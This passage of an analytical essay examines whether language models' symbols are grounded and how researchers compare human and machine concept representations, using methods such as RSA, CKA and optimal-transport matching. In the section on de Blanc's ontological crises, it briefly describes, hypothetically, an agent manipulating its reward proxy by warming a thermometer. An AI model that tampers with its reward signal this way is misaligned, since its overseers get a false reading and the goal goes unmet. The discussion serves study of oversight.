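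Othello is an unusually favorable case because fixed rules determine which moves are legal, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to ground a network's states only in limited domains. It is also unclear what the Othello states are grounded in. The game records fit any pieces that obey the same rules, not just wooden discs, so the states plausibly stand for positions in an abstract structure. This is enough to predict moves, but with animals or people, an overseer usually cares which things occupy the positions.

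Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a counterpart of Davidson's swamp copy, an untrained model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would respond to every prompt exactly as the trained model does, yet they hold that its states would refer to nothing, at least until it received some training. If they are right, an overseer can learn from a model's training that its states refer, but she can't learn from this how far to trust its answers, since the untrained model would give the same ones.

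### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's words to refer. One of their examples is CLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions by giving matching pairs similar vectors. They accept that CLIP has some sensorimotor grounding but doubt that it refers to anything, because its only standard of success is whether the picture and caption belong together.

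This doubt fits poorly with what they say about Othello-GPT. Representing dogs is surely an economical way to match thousands of dog photographs with thousands of captions about dogs. If efficiency can lead a text predictor to form a state that stands for a square on a board, it's hard to see why it could not lead CLIP to form one that stands for dogs.

Their view of robots is more persuasive. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps a robot can carry out. The robot's successes and failures never change the model, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. RT-2, by contrast, was trained further to turn camera images and instructions into successful movements. A state in RT-2 can persist because it helped the robot pick up the right object, which gives that state a function that depends on the object.

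### Meaning borrowed from human writers

Floridi, who helped formulate the zero semantical commitment condition, reached a different conclusion about language models. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that the models bypass the symbol grounding problem without solving it, by exploiting the connections people had made between words and the world before training began.

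Floridi and his co-authors compare two ways of answering a question. A person in a situation *h*, which includes what she knows and what she wants to find out, can consult reliable human writing and interpret it. She can also prompt a language model and interpret its output. Let *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) be the set of claims that an idealised person could draw from the writing, and *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) the set of claims the user draws from the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if

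$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h).$$

Any claim in the model's set but not the human set is a hallucination. Ambiguous prompts call for a stricter standard. If one person types "Is the bank safe?" beside a flooding river and another types it before depositing money, a model that receives only the words should assert only what is warranted in both situations. The scheme also includes people's direct experience of the world, which has no counterpart on the model's side.

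Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Floridi and colleagues that a language model has no direct contact with the world, but they dispute what follows from this. A person who learns the word "uranium" from a textbook also borrows its meaning, and her word still refers to uranium after she closes the book. Floridi and colleagues therefore need more than the fact that a model borrows meaning to show that its case is different. Their formal scheme cannot settle the question because it assumes that the user turns the model's output into claims, and someone who thinks the output already has a meaning would reject that assumption.

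The definition of soundness has a further drawback when the system knows more than its overseers. Floridi and his co-authors define a hallucination as an unwarranted claim, which they note can be true. If a model correctly concludes that a herring stock is about to collapse, but by a route that no person could reproduce from reliable sources, its conclusion counts as a hallucination. The standard can limit a model to conclusions that people could reach themselves, which is often what a user wants, but it does not distinguish discoveries from fabrications.

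### Reference as a pattern of use

Rhee accepts that language models may refer in a derivative way, through human language, but thinks that Coelho Mollo and Millière oversimplify reference by treating it as a link from one word to one thing, which he calls "referential atomism". Nobody can inspect such a link in another speaker's head, so people judge that someone is talking about Paris from how she distinguishes the French city from Paris, Texas, accepts corrections, answers questions and keeps to the topic. Rhee uses the term "referential profile" for the structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences and social uses behind this behaviour.

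On this account, relational grounding matters because people's dealings with the world shape the relations between words, and training turns these into relations between numbers inside the network. Rhee takes findings about internal features for particular entities, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, as indirect evidence that such patterns of relations exist and affect what a model produces.

A profile can be partly right, so it fits the evidence better than a link that is either present or absent. The language models that explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme had one part of the profile and lacked another. But the public signs that Rhee lists depend on other people recognising and correcting wrong uses. For cod and eels, these signs can support the claim that a model means what people mean by "fish". Where nobody can tell whether a use is wrong, nobody can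 check whether the model accepts correction, and two quite different profiles could look the same.

### Attention heads that carry a scene to a word

None of these arguments shows how a network would connect a word to a scene in front of it. To find out, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch. They used transcripts of adults talking with young children, in which the transcribers had also noted what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. So at the start of training, the "book" in the note "takes book from mother" had no more connection to the spoken "book" than to any other word.

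The researchers then tested whether a noun in the notes made the same noun more likely in speech. For instance, the notes might mention that a child asked for a new book, after which the child says "I love this", and the model has to supply the next word. In the control condition, the notes mention a toy. The test covered 100 common nouns with 10 sentence templates each, and every noun served as a control for the others. For a noun *v*, the measure was

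$$G(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,u}\!\left[\log \frac{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c,\, v_{\text{scene}})}{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c,\, u_{\text{scene}})}\right],$$

where *P* is the probability the model gives to the spoken word, *c* is a template and *u* is a different noun put into the notes. A positive value means that the matching scene helped.

The gain was positive and grew during training in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. LSTMs, older networks that compress everything they have read into a running summary, showed almost no gain. Simple association does not fully explain the result. Early in training, the gain was largest for nouns whose two tokens often occurred near each other, but this correlation later weakened while the gain kept growing.

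Wu and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In a 12-layer transformer, certain heads in the middle layers carried information from the scene noun to the position just before the spoken noun. They switched these heads off and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word; higher values mean worse predictions. As a control, they switched off an equal number of randomly chosen heads. They repeated the experiment on conversations about photographs, using image features in place of the transcribers' notes.

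| Heads switched off | Surprisal, written scenes | Surprisal, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | 7.69 |
| Random heads | 4.76 | 7.87 |
| Heads that carry the scene to the word | 5.62 | 8.40 |

With written scenes, removing about seven attention heads roughly halved the probability of the correct word, while removing randomly chosen heads made no difference. The effect was smaller with photographs. The results come from late checkpoints of two separately trained models, so their absolute values are not comparable.

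The experiment shows that the network uses the information, which meets the strict standard for a representation, but it is less clear whether it shows grounding. In the written version, the "scene" is a transcriber's description, so the heads connect one word to another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this version can be seen as a study of such connections between symbols, or symbol binding. The version with photographs is better evidence of grounding, because its image features came from a vision network trained without text. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, the heads in that version provide sensorimotor grounding, and training kept them because they carried information about what was in the picture.

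The experiment tested only familiar nouns, such as "book", "train" and "horse", and measured whether the right picture raised the probability of the right word. A model could pass this test even if it drew the boundary of "horse" where no person would. The researchers also found heads of the same kind in LLaVA-1.5, a full-scale model with seven billion parameters, but they did not run systematic interventions on that model.

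### Armstrong's ceiling

In the 2020 essay that introduced the Linear A encyclopaedia, Armstrong predicted that a lack of grounding would limit what language models could do. He thought the symbols of GPT-3 and its successors were almost certainly ungrounded, and he expected these models to level off at or near the highest current human ability.

Armstrong reasoned that a system could write like a person either by modelling people and enough of the universe from physics upwards, or by using a simpler model of how people produce text. The success of the early GPT models suggested to him that the simpler model works. As long as it does, the network is under no pressure to develop the full one. He listed possible sources of this pressure, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) and people ranking the network's outputs. Even under pressure, the network would develop the full model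 only if that model was significantly better and if the steps towards it also brought enough improvement. He thought that the full model might well be better, but that the network was very unlikely to reach it.

Developers soon applied the pressure Armstrong had described through preference tuning, in which people rank a model's outputs. The best-known form then uses reinforcement learning to raise the model's score based on those rankings. Armstrong's argument therefore allowed for these later systems to surpass human ability, although he did not expect it. A model trained only to predict text might still have levelled off.

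By 2026 the results were difficult to reconcile with a firm ceiling. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that language models have found new mathematical constructions and contributed to solutions of open scientific problems. This doesn't prove superhuman ability, since human researchers do the same, but each such result goes beyond what people had already worked out and written down. In the paper's own experiments on two families of models, a higher monofact rate, the proportion of facts that appear only once in the training data, consistently led to more discoveries. Earlier work had linked the same rate to hallucination. Discoveries and hallucinations are both statements that the training data do not contain, so a model that never went beyond its data could not produce either.

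*InquiTree* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested AI agents on research tasks drawn from 30 papers and compared papers published before and after each model's training data ended. The agents did worse on the later papers, which, according to the study, suggests that they retrieve and combine existing knowledge better than they extend it. Some of the gap may arise because a model can score well on the earlier papers by recalling published answers instead of reasoning. Stronger models have also come out since the study appeared in June 2026. The results give good reason to distrust scores on old problems, but they are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

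Even if the ceiling is gone, that doesn't show that the models' symbols are grounded. Armstrong inferred the ceiling from the lack of grounding, and that inference may have been wrong. Chess engines passed the best human players without anyone first settling what their internal states mean. Success in mathematics is especially weak evidence of grounding, because a mathematical symbol's meaning may lie largely in its relations to other symbols, as Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for logical words.

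The choice between a full physical model and a simple model of text also leaves out the models in between. Othello-GPT models a board without modelling electrons. A language model could likewise have states that track cities, people and fish stocks, and people get by with models of this kind too. Armstrong's evidence that GPT-3 did not simulate its readers from physics upwards is good evidence against a very demanding sort of understanding, but it does little to settle whether "rabbit" in the model referred to rabbits.

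### Training a model on the past

As a direct test of grounding, Armstrong proposed giving a GPT model all the physics papers written up to 1904, perhaps without those of Hendrik Lorentz, whose work came close to special relativity, and seeing whether it produces Einstein's theories. He wrote that he would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it did, because the model would need a grounded understanding of physics.

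People have since begun to build models that could be used for such a test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. Relativity had already been published by then, so a researcher would have to test this model on a later discovery, such as nuclear fission. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a network that fits the test more closely. It has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on general text and then physics texts from before 1900. Its planned later stages include reinforcement learning for discovery.

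It is difficult to keep later text out of such a model's training data. GPT-1900 needed a separate base model for this version because the standard one had been trained on some text from after 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this kind of leakage with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A model that can recall events from after its supposed cutoff must have been trained on later text. Even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account of it. A model that produced relativity would have to pass checks like these before anyone could credit it with the discovery.

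Reinforcement learning can also leak the answer, since whoever designs the reward already knows it. If the reward favours steps towards relativity, the model may arrive there because its trainers guided it. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the 3.29-billion-parameter model is small beside current systems and had only the surviving writing of one period to learn from. It might fail for lack of capacity or data even if its concepts of mass and motion referred to the same quantities as a physicist's.

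## Measuring the similarity of human and machine representations

A network's state for "horse" may refer to horses and still be related to the network's other states in a way no person would recognise. An overseer can't check this by comparing her concept of a horse directly with the network's vector, because the two have no common format. But she can compare how people and the network relate horses to other things. If people find a horse more like a donkey than like a lorry, and the network's vector for "horse" is closer to its vector for "donkey" than to its vector for "lorry", then people and the network agree on that comparison.

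Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, surveyed comparisons of representations in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, and found that most involve the same five choices. Researchers choose the items, the two systems, a way to measure each system's response, a format for the measurements, and a function that turns the result into one score. In one example, the systems were a monkey and a person who looked at the same pictures. Electrodes recorded activity in the monkey's visual cortex, and a scanner recorded it in the person's. Because no electrode corresponds to any one point in the scan, the researchers calculated how differently each brain responded to each pair of pictures and then compared the two sets of differences.

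### Collecting judgements and vectors

The simplest way to collect human judgements is to ask for ratings. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with those of the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' ratings were close to people's on properties such as emotion, but less close on how strongly a word is tied to the senses or to movement.

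The odd-one-out task avoids a problem with similarity ratings, which is that one person's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8. Participants see three items, say a cat, a dog and a bus, and pick the one least like the others. Someone who picks the bus has judged the cat and the dog to be the most similar pair. The similarity of cat and dog is the proportion of trials, over many different third items, in which people leave them together.

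Researchers can give a chatbot the same task and record its answers. They can also look inside a network by giving it each item, recording the activations of a chosen layer as a vector, and calculating a distance between every two vectors. A common choice is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

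### Comparing distances among four items

Representational similarity analysis compares the human distances with the machine's. For *n* items there are *N* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Write *D*<sup>H</sup><sub>ij</sub> for the human distance between items *i* and *j*, and *D*<sup>M</sup><sub>ij</sub> for the model's. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA} = \rho\big(\{D^{H}_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^{M}_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big).$$

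Here ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. This suits the comparison because human and machine distances have no common unit. If no two distances are tied, and *d*<sub>p</sub> is the difference between the two ranks of pair *p*, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{p} d_p^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Four items make six pairs. In this invented example, rank 1 is the closest pair and rank 6 the most distant.

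| Pair | Human rank | Model's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Car, bus | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, car | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cat, bus | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Dog, car | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog, bus | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. The rankings differ only in that people judge the cat and the dog to be the closest pair, while in the model the car and the bus are closer.

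Four items are a weak test, even when the score is as high as 0.94. The six distances are not independent, because moving the cat changes three of them. One way to judge the score is to swap the names on the model's side and see how high the wrong labellings score. There are 24 ways to assign the four names, including the correct one.

| Labelling of the model's items | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation |
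|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0.94 |
| Car and bus exchanged | 6 | 0.83 |
| Cat exchanged with car, dog with bus | 8 | 0.77 |
| Cat and dog exchanged | 22 | 0.37 |

The correct labelling scores higher than the other 23, which would happen by chance about one time in 24. But a network that had swapped its representations of the animals and the vehicles would still score 0.77, because the two animals are close to each other, the two vehicles are close to each other, and the two pairs are far apart.

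Real comparisons often give much lower figures, partly because the measurements are noisy. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a study that compared word vectors with the brain activity of people listening to stories. The average correlation was about 0.086 for vectors that use a word's context and 0.057 for vectors that do not. Researchers therefore often judge a model's score against a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach given how much the human data vary.

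### What centred kernel alignment ignores

Another widely used measure starts from similarities instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks with one another. Let *X* be a table with one row for each item, holding that item's vector in the first system, and let *Y* be the same for the second system. The products *K* = *XX*<sup>T</sup> and *L* = *YY*<sup>T</sup> then contain the similarity of every two items in each system. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

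$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KHKH)\,\operatorname{tr}(LHLH)}}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix *H* subtracts averages, so the result does not depend on where either system's vectors are centred. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables of similarities and runs from 0 to 1.

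Every such measure ignores some differences between two systems, and these are called its invariances. CKA doesn't change if all of a system's vectors are rotated together or multiplied by the same number, which is reasonable because training the same network twice from different random starting values can give two spaces that differ in roughly this way. Some older measures also ignore any stretching of individual directions, as long as it can be undone. This ignores too much when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are items. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure then gives every arrangement of linearly independent vectors the same score, because some transformation of this kind turns any one arrangement into any other. Networks often have thousands of dimensions, and many psychological experiments use fewer items than that.

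CKA avoids this trap, but it depends mostly on the largest differences between items. Suppose the human vectors have two numbers. The first is 3 for an animal and −3 for a vehicle, and the second is 1 for the larger of each kind and −1 for the smaller. The cat is then (3, −1), the dog (3, 1), the car (−3, −1) and the bus (−3, 1). Now take a network that keeps only the first number. It cannot tell a cat from a dog or a car from a bus, yet the formula gives

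$$\text{CKA} = \frac{36^2}{36\sqrt{36^2+4^2}} \approx 0.99.$$

An overseer would learn very little from that figure about whether a network has a concept of dogs. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a variant that counts only pairs that are near neighbours in both systems, which gives more weight to local structure.

Regression allows more freedom because it can give each of the network's dimensions whatever weight best predicts the human data. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, used regression to compare vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They reduced each model's vectors to 300 numbers, fitted the regression on some of the photographs and tested it on the others. In the higher visual areas of the brain, the median model reached roughly 60 per cent of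 the noise ceiling. Much of the information needed to predict these areas is therefore present in the models in an easily readable form. This does not show that the models give that information the same prominence as the brain does, or that they use it.

### Matching items without their names

All these measures need to know which of the machine's vectors belongs to the cat. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment does not, and tries to work out the matching from the distances alone. It belongs to optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that looks for the cheapest way to move one pile of sand into the shape of another. Ordinary optimal transport needs to know the cost of moving each grain to each new place. There is no such cost for moving a human "cat" to a point in a network, because the two are in different spaces. The Gromov-Wasserstein method therefore compares distances within one space with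 distances within the other:

$$\min_{T}\ \sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\big(D^{H}_{ik}-D^{M}_{jl}\big)^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{kl}.$$

*T*<sub>ij</sub> is the amount of human item *i* that the method assigns to machine item *j*. With *n* items of equal weight on each side, each row and column of *T* must sum to 1/*n*. A matching is good if it assigns human items that are close together to machine items that are close together. The two sets of distances must first be put on a comparable scale, such as ranks.

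If the items must be matched one to one, the method can try every possible matching. In the four-item example, it would calculate the sum of squared differences for all 24 labellings and choose the labelling with the smallest sum, which is the correct one, without using the names. The number of matchings grows quickly, reaching 3,628,800 for ten items, so for larger sets programs search for a good matching and usually can't guarantee that it is the best.

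Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Schnaus and colleagues that matched vision models to language models in the one-to-one version of this problem, known as quadratic assignment. On a set of ten classes, small enough to check every matching, up to 100 per cent of the matches were correct. A faster program then sorted images from CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, without learning from any labelled pairs of images and words. It got 51.1 per cent right, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

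A few known matches also help. In a simulation of how children learn words, which Ramidi and Scharp also discuss, a program matched two new words to two new images by choosing the pairing that best fitted the relations to concepts it had already learned. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 learned concepts and about 90 per cent with 83.

These methods work only if the distances are irregular enough. If cat and dog were exactly as close as car and bus, and the four distances between an animal and a vehicle were all equal, eight of the 24 possible matchings would fit perfectly. Even a unique best matching would not establish that the matched symbols refer to the same things.

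### Chatbots and 1,854 objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two chatbots the odd-one-out task with 1,854 everyday objects from the THINGS collection. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Newer models have since replaced both. The objects form about 1.06 billion groups of three, too many to test, so the researchers had each chatbot judge the 4.7 million groups that 12,340 people had judged in an earlier study.

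The researchers then looked for 66 numbers for each object that would predict the choices. Each number is a score on one dimension, and measures how strongly the object has some property, such as being an animal or being food. Objects that score high on the same dimensions count as similar. They fitted the dimensions separately for each chatbot and compared them with 66 dimensions from the human choices.

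| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the system's own new choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those predictions | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the correct one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

The first row shows how well the 66 numbers predict each system's own behaviour (guessing would give 33.3 per cent). A chatbot whose judgements were consistent but quite unlike people's could score well there. The last row is more relevant to agreement with people, though a correlation of 0.4 is a fairly low threshold, since one dimension then accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in the other.

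People had dimensions for red, white and black and for shapes such as tubes, which the chatbots mostly lacked. The chatbots had separate dimensions for things like livestock, headwear and frozen treats. Du and colleagues point out that the lack of a separate livestock dimension in people's choices doesn't mean that people can't tell livestock from wild animals.

The researchers also compared the two ways of measuring similarity in a machine. For 48 objects, similarities based on the choices of Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts images, correlated at 0.70 with the human ones, while those based on distances between its vectors correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which accepts only text, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.49. Qwen2-VL's vectors came from the part of the network that processes images, while its answers came from the whole network, so the vectors may not have captured knowledge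 that influenced the answers. The 0.70 correlation is stronger evidence about how the model judges objects when asked than about any particular internal state.

### Retraining vision models on human judgements

A low score can also mean that a network has the right information but gives it the wrong weight. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that vision models often group closely related things sensibly but handle broad categories badly. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The researchers tried to correct this by retraining the models.

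They began with a vision model that would act as a teacher, and fitted a transformation *x*′ = *Wx* + *b* of its vectors to human choices on the THINGS objects. If *S*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of objects *i* and *j* after the transformation, the teacher's probability of leaving objects *a* and *b* together is

$$q(\{a,b\}\mid\{i,j,k\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

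The fitting brought these probabilities close to the human ones, including in cases where people were unsure. A penalty kept *W* close to a simple rescaling, to preserve the model's existing information about near neighbours. The teacher then judged many triplets from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the researchers trained other vision models to reproduce its judgements.

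To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three types of triplet, each for a different level of abstraction. The table gives the lowest and highest rates at which the models chose the same item as most people.

| Type of triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items from broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
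| Items from the same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two items from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Some of the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than people did. The human figure, in the last column, is how often one person matches the majority of the others. Individuals have quirks that the majority averages out, and a model trained to predict typical answers has fewer quirks, so it can score above the human figure without being more humanlike than a person.

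The models also became more uncertain where people hesitated. For broadly different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. The models also did better in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to classify photographs after seeing one labelled example of each class. But human-like structure may not always help. The 2023 survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues cites a study of learning from a few examples in which models very like people and models very unlike them both did well, and those in between did worst.

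The new human choices are a real test because the models had not trained on them. But the teacher labelled its ImageNet triplets without anyone checking each one, which was safe only because people could have checked them. If people had been unable to interpret the photographs, the teacher would still have produced labels, and nobody could have told whether they extended human judgement correctly.

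### Categories and their typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts* by comparing language models with human judgments from classic experiments of the 1970s. The judgments covered 1,049 items in 34 categories and included how typical each item was of its category (a robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin). The researchers tested more than 40 models, from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They did not test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude because they needed access to the models' vectors.

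One study clustered each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. It measured the overlap between the groups and the categories with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance overlap and 1 for identical groupings. The best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

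The models matched human judgments of typicality much less well. The researchers compared human ratings with the cosine similarity between the vectors for an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird". BERT reached a rank correlation of 0.38, but most of the newer text-generating models were below 0.15. By this test, the models' representations roughly separate birds from other things but do not reflect which birds people find typical.

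The third comparison concerned efficiency. A good set of categories should be simple, and its members should resemble one another. Shani and colleagues combined the two demands in a single cost, where lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\|e_i-\bar e_c\|^2.$$

The first term is how many bits an item's category reveals about which item it is. For four items, it is 0 if they all share one category, 1 if cat and dog form one category and car and bus another, and 2 if each item has its own. The second term is the average squared distance of an item's vector *e*<sub>i</sub> from the centre of its category. β sets the balance between the two terms.

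The models' clusters had a lower loss than the human categories in every case. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that look inefficient but support flexible reasoning. They may be right, but the comparison favours the models because the clustering method, *k*-means, chooses clusters to make the loss's second term small, and nobody chose the human categories that way.

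The typicality result also depends on how the researchers extracted the models' representations. The strongest figures came from the input layer, where a word's vector does not depend on context. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that vectors taken from language models as they inferred a concept from its context predicted human judgements well and matched patterns of brain activity. The two results are compatible if information about which birds are typical appears in a model only after it has processed more than the word alone. An overseer who finds a poor match in one layer should check other layers and the model's answers before concluding that the concept is missing.

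### Items nobody has judged

Scores also depend heavily on which items researchers include. *Human alignment of neural network representations* reports that human concepts of food and animals are easy to recover from vision models, while the match is weak for objects related to sport or royalty. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, 18 people and GPT-4o compared objects of one fixed shape in 32 different materials. The people and GPT-4o agreed on the odd one out in 47 per cent of 1,193 triplets, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. A researcher could raise a model's overall score by adding animals or lower it by adding materials.

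In a large collection of items, one misplaced concept hardly affects the overall similarity score. The 1,854 THINGS objects form about 1.7 million pairs, and each object appears in only 1,853 of them, or about 0.1 per cent. A network could represent an eel as similar to a garden hose with almost no effect on its score. An overseer who cares about one concept needs the distances between that concept and the others, and probably many more judgements about it than a general test collects.

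Human similarity judgements also vary. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their models ignore context, that judgements may differ systematically between individuals and cultures, and that human judgements contradict one another. Asked which of a whale, a tuna and a cow is the odd one out, a person thinking about body shape will pick the cow and one thinking about ancestry will pick the tuna, so an average of such answers may not match anyone's concept.

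More careful sampling can reduce these problems, but only for items that people can judge. Every measure in this section needs human data, and even Gromov-Wasserstein alignment starts from a table of the distances people perceive between items. If nobody can say how an item relates to the others, its row in that table is blank. Suppose people have compared cats, cows, herring and tuna but cannot place a newly discovered sea creature. Two networks that agree about everything else will get the same score, even if one puts the creature beside the herring and the other puts it beside the cow.

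## Translating between two models of the world by their structure

A table of distances between concepts cannot place a sea creature that nobody has compared with anything. But a model of the world usually also predicts what will happen after an action, and those predictions can help to match its states with the states of another model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc used such predictions to translate an agent's goal from an old model of the world into a better one.

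### Goals stated in an outdated model

De Blanc describes an agent that starts with a model of the world that its programmers understand. They define its goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every state in the model, with higher numbers for better states. The agent then learns from experience and replaces the model with a more accurate one. Its utility function has no values for the new model's states, so the agent cannot tell which outcomes to pursue until it finds some way to translate the old values. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

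One of his examples is an agent that believes in classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its classical model, temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not contain them at all.

A goal defined over the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way and always tries to maximise the values that arrive through its reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. If the reward depends on a thermometer reading of 20 degrees, the agent could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold.

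He wanted a procedure that programmers could run before switching the agent on. They would write a utility function for one model they understand, and the procedure would extend it to every other model the agent might come to believe. For simplicity, he worked with one old model and one new one.

### Two models that simulate each other

The method applies to models with a finite number of states that the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. A matrix *T*<sup>x</sup> holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action *x*, and a matrix *A* holds the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

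The translation is a stochastic map φ from new states to old ones, meaning that it can divide a new state among several old ones. Each column of φ gives the shares for one new state. If the row *u* lists the old utilities, the translated utilities are *u*φ, so the value of a new state is an average of old values, weighted by its shares.

To find φ, de Blanc introduced a second map from old states to new ones, written ψ here, and measured how well each model could simulate the other. One can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there, and translating the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the error when a distribution *q* approximates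 a true distribution *p*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero if the two agree, and it grows as *q* gives less probability to what actually happens. For matrices, *D* is the sum over their columns. De Blanc looked for the φ and ψ that minimise the total

$$\sum_{x\in M}\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

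where *M* is the set of actions. The last two terms follow the paper's explanation in words, because its formula has an extra map in each, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible.

The names of the states have no effect on this total. De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on structure, and to match two models exactly if their structures are the same and almost exactly if their structures are almost the same. He expected an old and a new model to be similar because both describe the same reality. This assumption is safe when an agent has miscounted the rooms in a building, but less safe when it has replaced a model based on atoms with one based on quantum fields.

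### A corridor with five locations instead of four

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, but stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. Its sensor reports "left end", "right end" or "neither", and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

A program began with random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. It sometimes got stuck at a solution that no small change could improve, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result:

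| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These are the entries of φ, with a column for each new location and a row for each old one, both numbered from the left. Each new end location maps to the old location at the same end, and the new location next to each end maps to its old counterpart. The new middle location maps almost equally to the second and third old locations.

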